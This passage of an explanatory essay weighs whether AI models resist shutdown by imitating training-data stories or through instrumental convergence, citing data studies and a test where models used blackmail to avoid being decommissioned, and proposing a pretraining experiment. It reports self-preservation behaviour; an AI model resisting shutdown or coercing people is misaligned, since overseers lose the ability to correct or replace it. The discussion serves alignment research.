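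Asking people to write less about dangerous AI would do the most harm of any response and probably help the least. Even when Tice and colleagues added documents only near the end of pretraining, they used about 500 million tokens, and one more essay is, in AI Futures Project's phrase, "a drop in the ocean". For the request to make a difference, everyone who might write such an essay would have to stay silent, including people who had found a real fault in a system. One commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* also expected people to use the theory as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who warned about AI, by saying that the warnings were the real danger.

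The case for care may be stronger for text about a particular model. An expert who spoke to AI Futures Project was more worried about papers that name an AI system, because a later version might identify with it. Something like this seems to have happened with Claude 4 and Anthropic's transcripts. Researchers could still publish such transcripts and ask companies to leave them out of training. Tice and colleagues have released their invented documents for other researchers to study, including more than seven million about AIs behaving badly.

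### Imitation or instrumental convergence?

A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article thought the whole theory was mistaken. In the writer's view, fictional AIs resist shutdown, and real ones would too, because an AI can't achieve its goal once it is off. If so, changing the stories would do nothing about the cause.

Both explanations could be true. A model could acquire a goal in post-training that gives it a reason to avoid being replaced, and learn from its training data that an AI in this position might use blackmail. In the blackmail test, models often wrote that they had to act because being decommissioned would stop them from serving American interests. Omohundro described exactly this reasoning in 2008, but the models could have copied it along with the behaviour, because their training data from the internet probably included his work, or at least people repeating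 it.

Each explanation has some evidence that the other can't easily account for. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned to take control of blocks and ramps without being trained on any text. Tice and colleagues, however, changed their models' choices a great deal by changing only the text they were trained on. Nobody had rewarded those models for reaching a goal, so they had little reason to treat shutdown as an obstacle.

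The explanations also make different predictions. If imitation is the main cause, better text and broader safety training should keep reducing the problem. If the main cause is instrumental convergence, the problem should return as companies train models to pursue difficult goals for longer, even if those models have read only about kind and obedient machines. Researchers could test this by pretraining one model on ordinary text and another on text without discussion of AI. They could then give both the same reinforcement learning on long, difficult tasks and see which resisted shutdown or gathered resources it didn't need.

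In the main studies, neither Tice and colleagues nor Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for succeeding. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived reinforcement learning, but they had chosen exercises meant to make the model less harmful. Rewarding only success would be a much harder test of what the model had learned from good stories.
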